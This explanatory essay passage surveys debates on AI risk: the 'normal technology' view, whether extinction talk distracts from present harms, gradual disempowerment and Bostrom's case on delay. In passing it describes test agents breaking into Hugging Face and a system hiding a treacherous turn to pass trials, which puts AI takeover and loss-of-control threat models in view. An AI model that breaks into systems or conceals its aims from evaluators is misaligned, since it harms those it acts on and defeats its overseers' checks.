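Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in a 2025 essay that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides this change into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor, and a few people start to use it. Organizations and habits adapt only later. Each stage takes time, and a model's high test score doesn't show that the product is useful.

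Critics of Bostrom's argument say that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. A hospital or a power company will not hand important decisions to a system that has not proved itself on smaller ones. A machine that takes its instructions too literally would fail at tasks like ordering stationery long before anyone let it run a factory, so people would stop it before it could cause the paperclip catastrophe.

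Forecasts that AI's abilities would grow slowly have done badly. A January prediction from Planned Obsolescence about how well AI would handle long software tasks by the end of the year already looked too cautious by early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Another January prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have failed within months, though the case was less clear on inspection. Narayanan and Kapoor did not make these forecasts. Their main forecast is about how quickly society will change over decades, and a year and a half is too short to test it.

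The view is strongest against the idea that a clever system would run the economy within weeks of its invention. It is a weaker argument against the danger of a system that acts before anybody adopts it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and they had no customers. Caution among hospitals doesn't help if something goes wrong first at the AI company. A system planning a treacherous turn would also pass the trial that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

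### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics object less to the estimated probability of doom than to the attention it gets. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the same complaint from critics who say that issues such as discrimination, privacy and labor rights are being neglected.

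Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI does now. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. All the groups remained more worried about those immediate harms than about catastrophe.

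One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

The complaint therefore looks wrong about ordinary readers, at least in the minutes after they see a few headlines. It could still be right about legislators, who have limited time, or foundations, which have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study either group. Even if the distraction were real, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it wouldn't be evidence about how likely extinction is.

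### Losing control without a takeover

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. She distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can't withstand a shock. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in elections while cyberattacks damage hospitals and banks. A war or long blackout that a healthier society would have survived could then cause a permanent collapse.

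Experts do expect harms that could accumulate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. It is much less certain that such events would add up to an existential catastrophe. Societies often recover from disasters, and some rebuild stronger than before, so Kasirzadeh's scenario would require damage to occur faster than societies can repair it.

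Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe another route, which they call gradual disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their view that the danger may come from several social systems at once, "each individually moving away from human influence and control." Governments, companies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and buy things. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from people's work. It loses a lot if they are sick, uneducated or on strike. If AI does most of the work and people's share falls to $5, the government loses little revenue if it neglects them or they go on strike.

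This scenario can happen without any AI having a bad goal. Each AI may do exactly what its owner asks, and each owner may have good commercial reasons to replace one more department with AI. Mechanisms that make every AI obey its own principal would not prevent this outcome, just as cars that obey their drivers can still end up in a traffic jam.

A slow process leaves time to respond. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds while their votes still count. The worry is that people would be losing their means of responding during that time. Experts in the same survey gave about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

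These critics reject the idea of a single machine seizing power, but accepting their arguments should raise a person's total estimate of the risk. Carlsmith counted only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power for themselves. Someone who assigns a 5 percent probability to those catastrophes, and another 5 percent to an unrelated gradual loss of control, should put the combined risk at nearly 10 percent.

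### The cost of waiting

Bostrom argued in his 2026 paper on timing that delaying superintelligence to reduce the risk would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases of old age that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Suppose a person has 40 years left and could live for 1,400 with the medicine that a safe superintelligence would develop. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it gives that person an expected 1,400 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97 percent.

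The figure is startling because it compares launching now with never launching. Comparing it with waiting a year gives a very different result. An average person has roughly a 0.75 percent chance of dying in that year. If launching today carries a 20 percent risk, waiting improves the chance of surviving to enjoy the medicine as long as the year's research lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's advice to pause before full deployment fits this reasoning, which is an objection only to a pause that continues after research has stopped helping.

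People would also disagree about when to stop waiting. A frail person with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year would want a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by more than 4 percentage points, while a healthy twenty-year-old might accept the delay for less than a tenth of a point. If weaker AI systems could find some of the cures in the meantime, everyone would lose less by waiting. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out people not yet born. For anyone who counts them, even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many years of delay.
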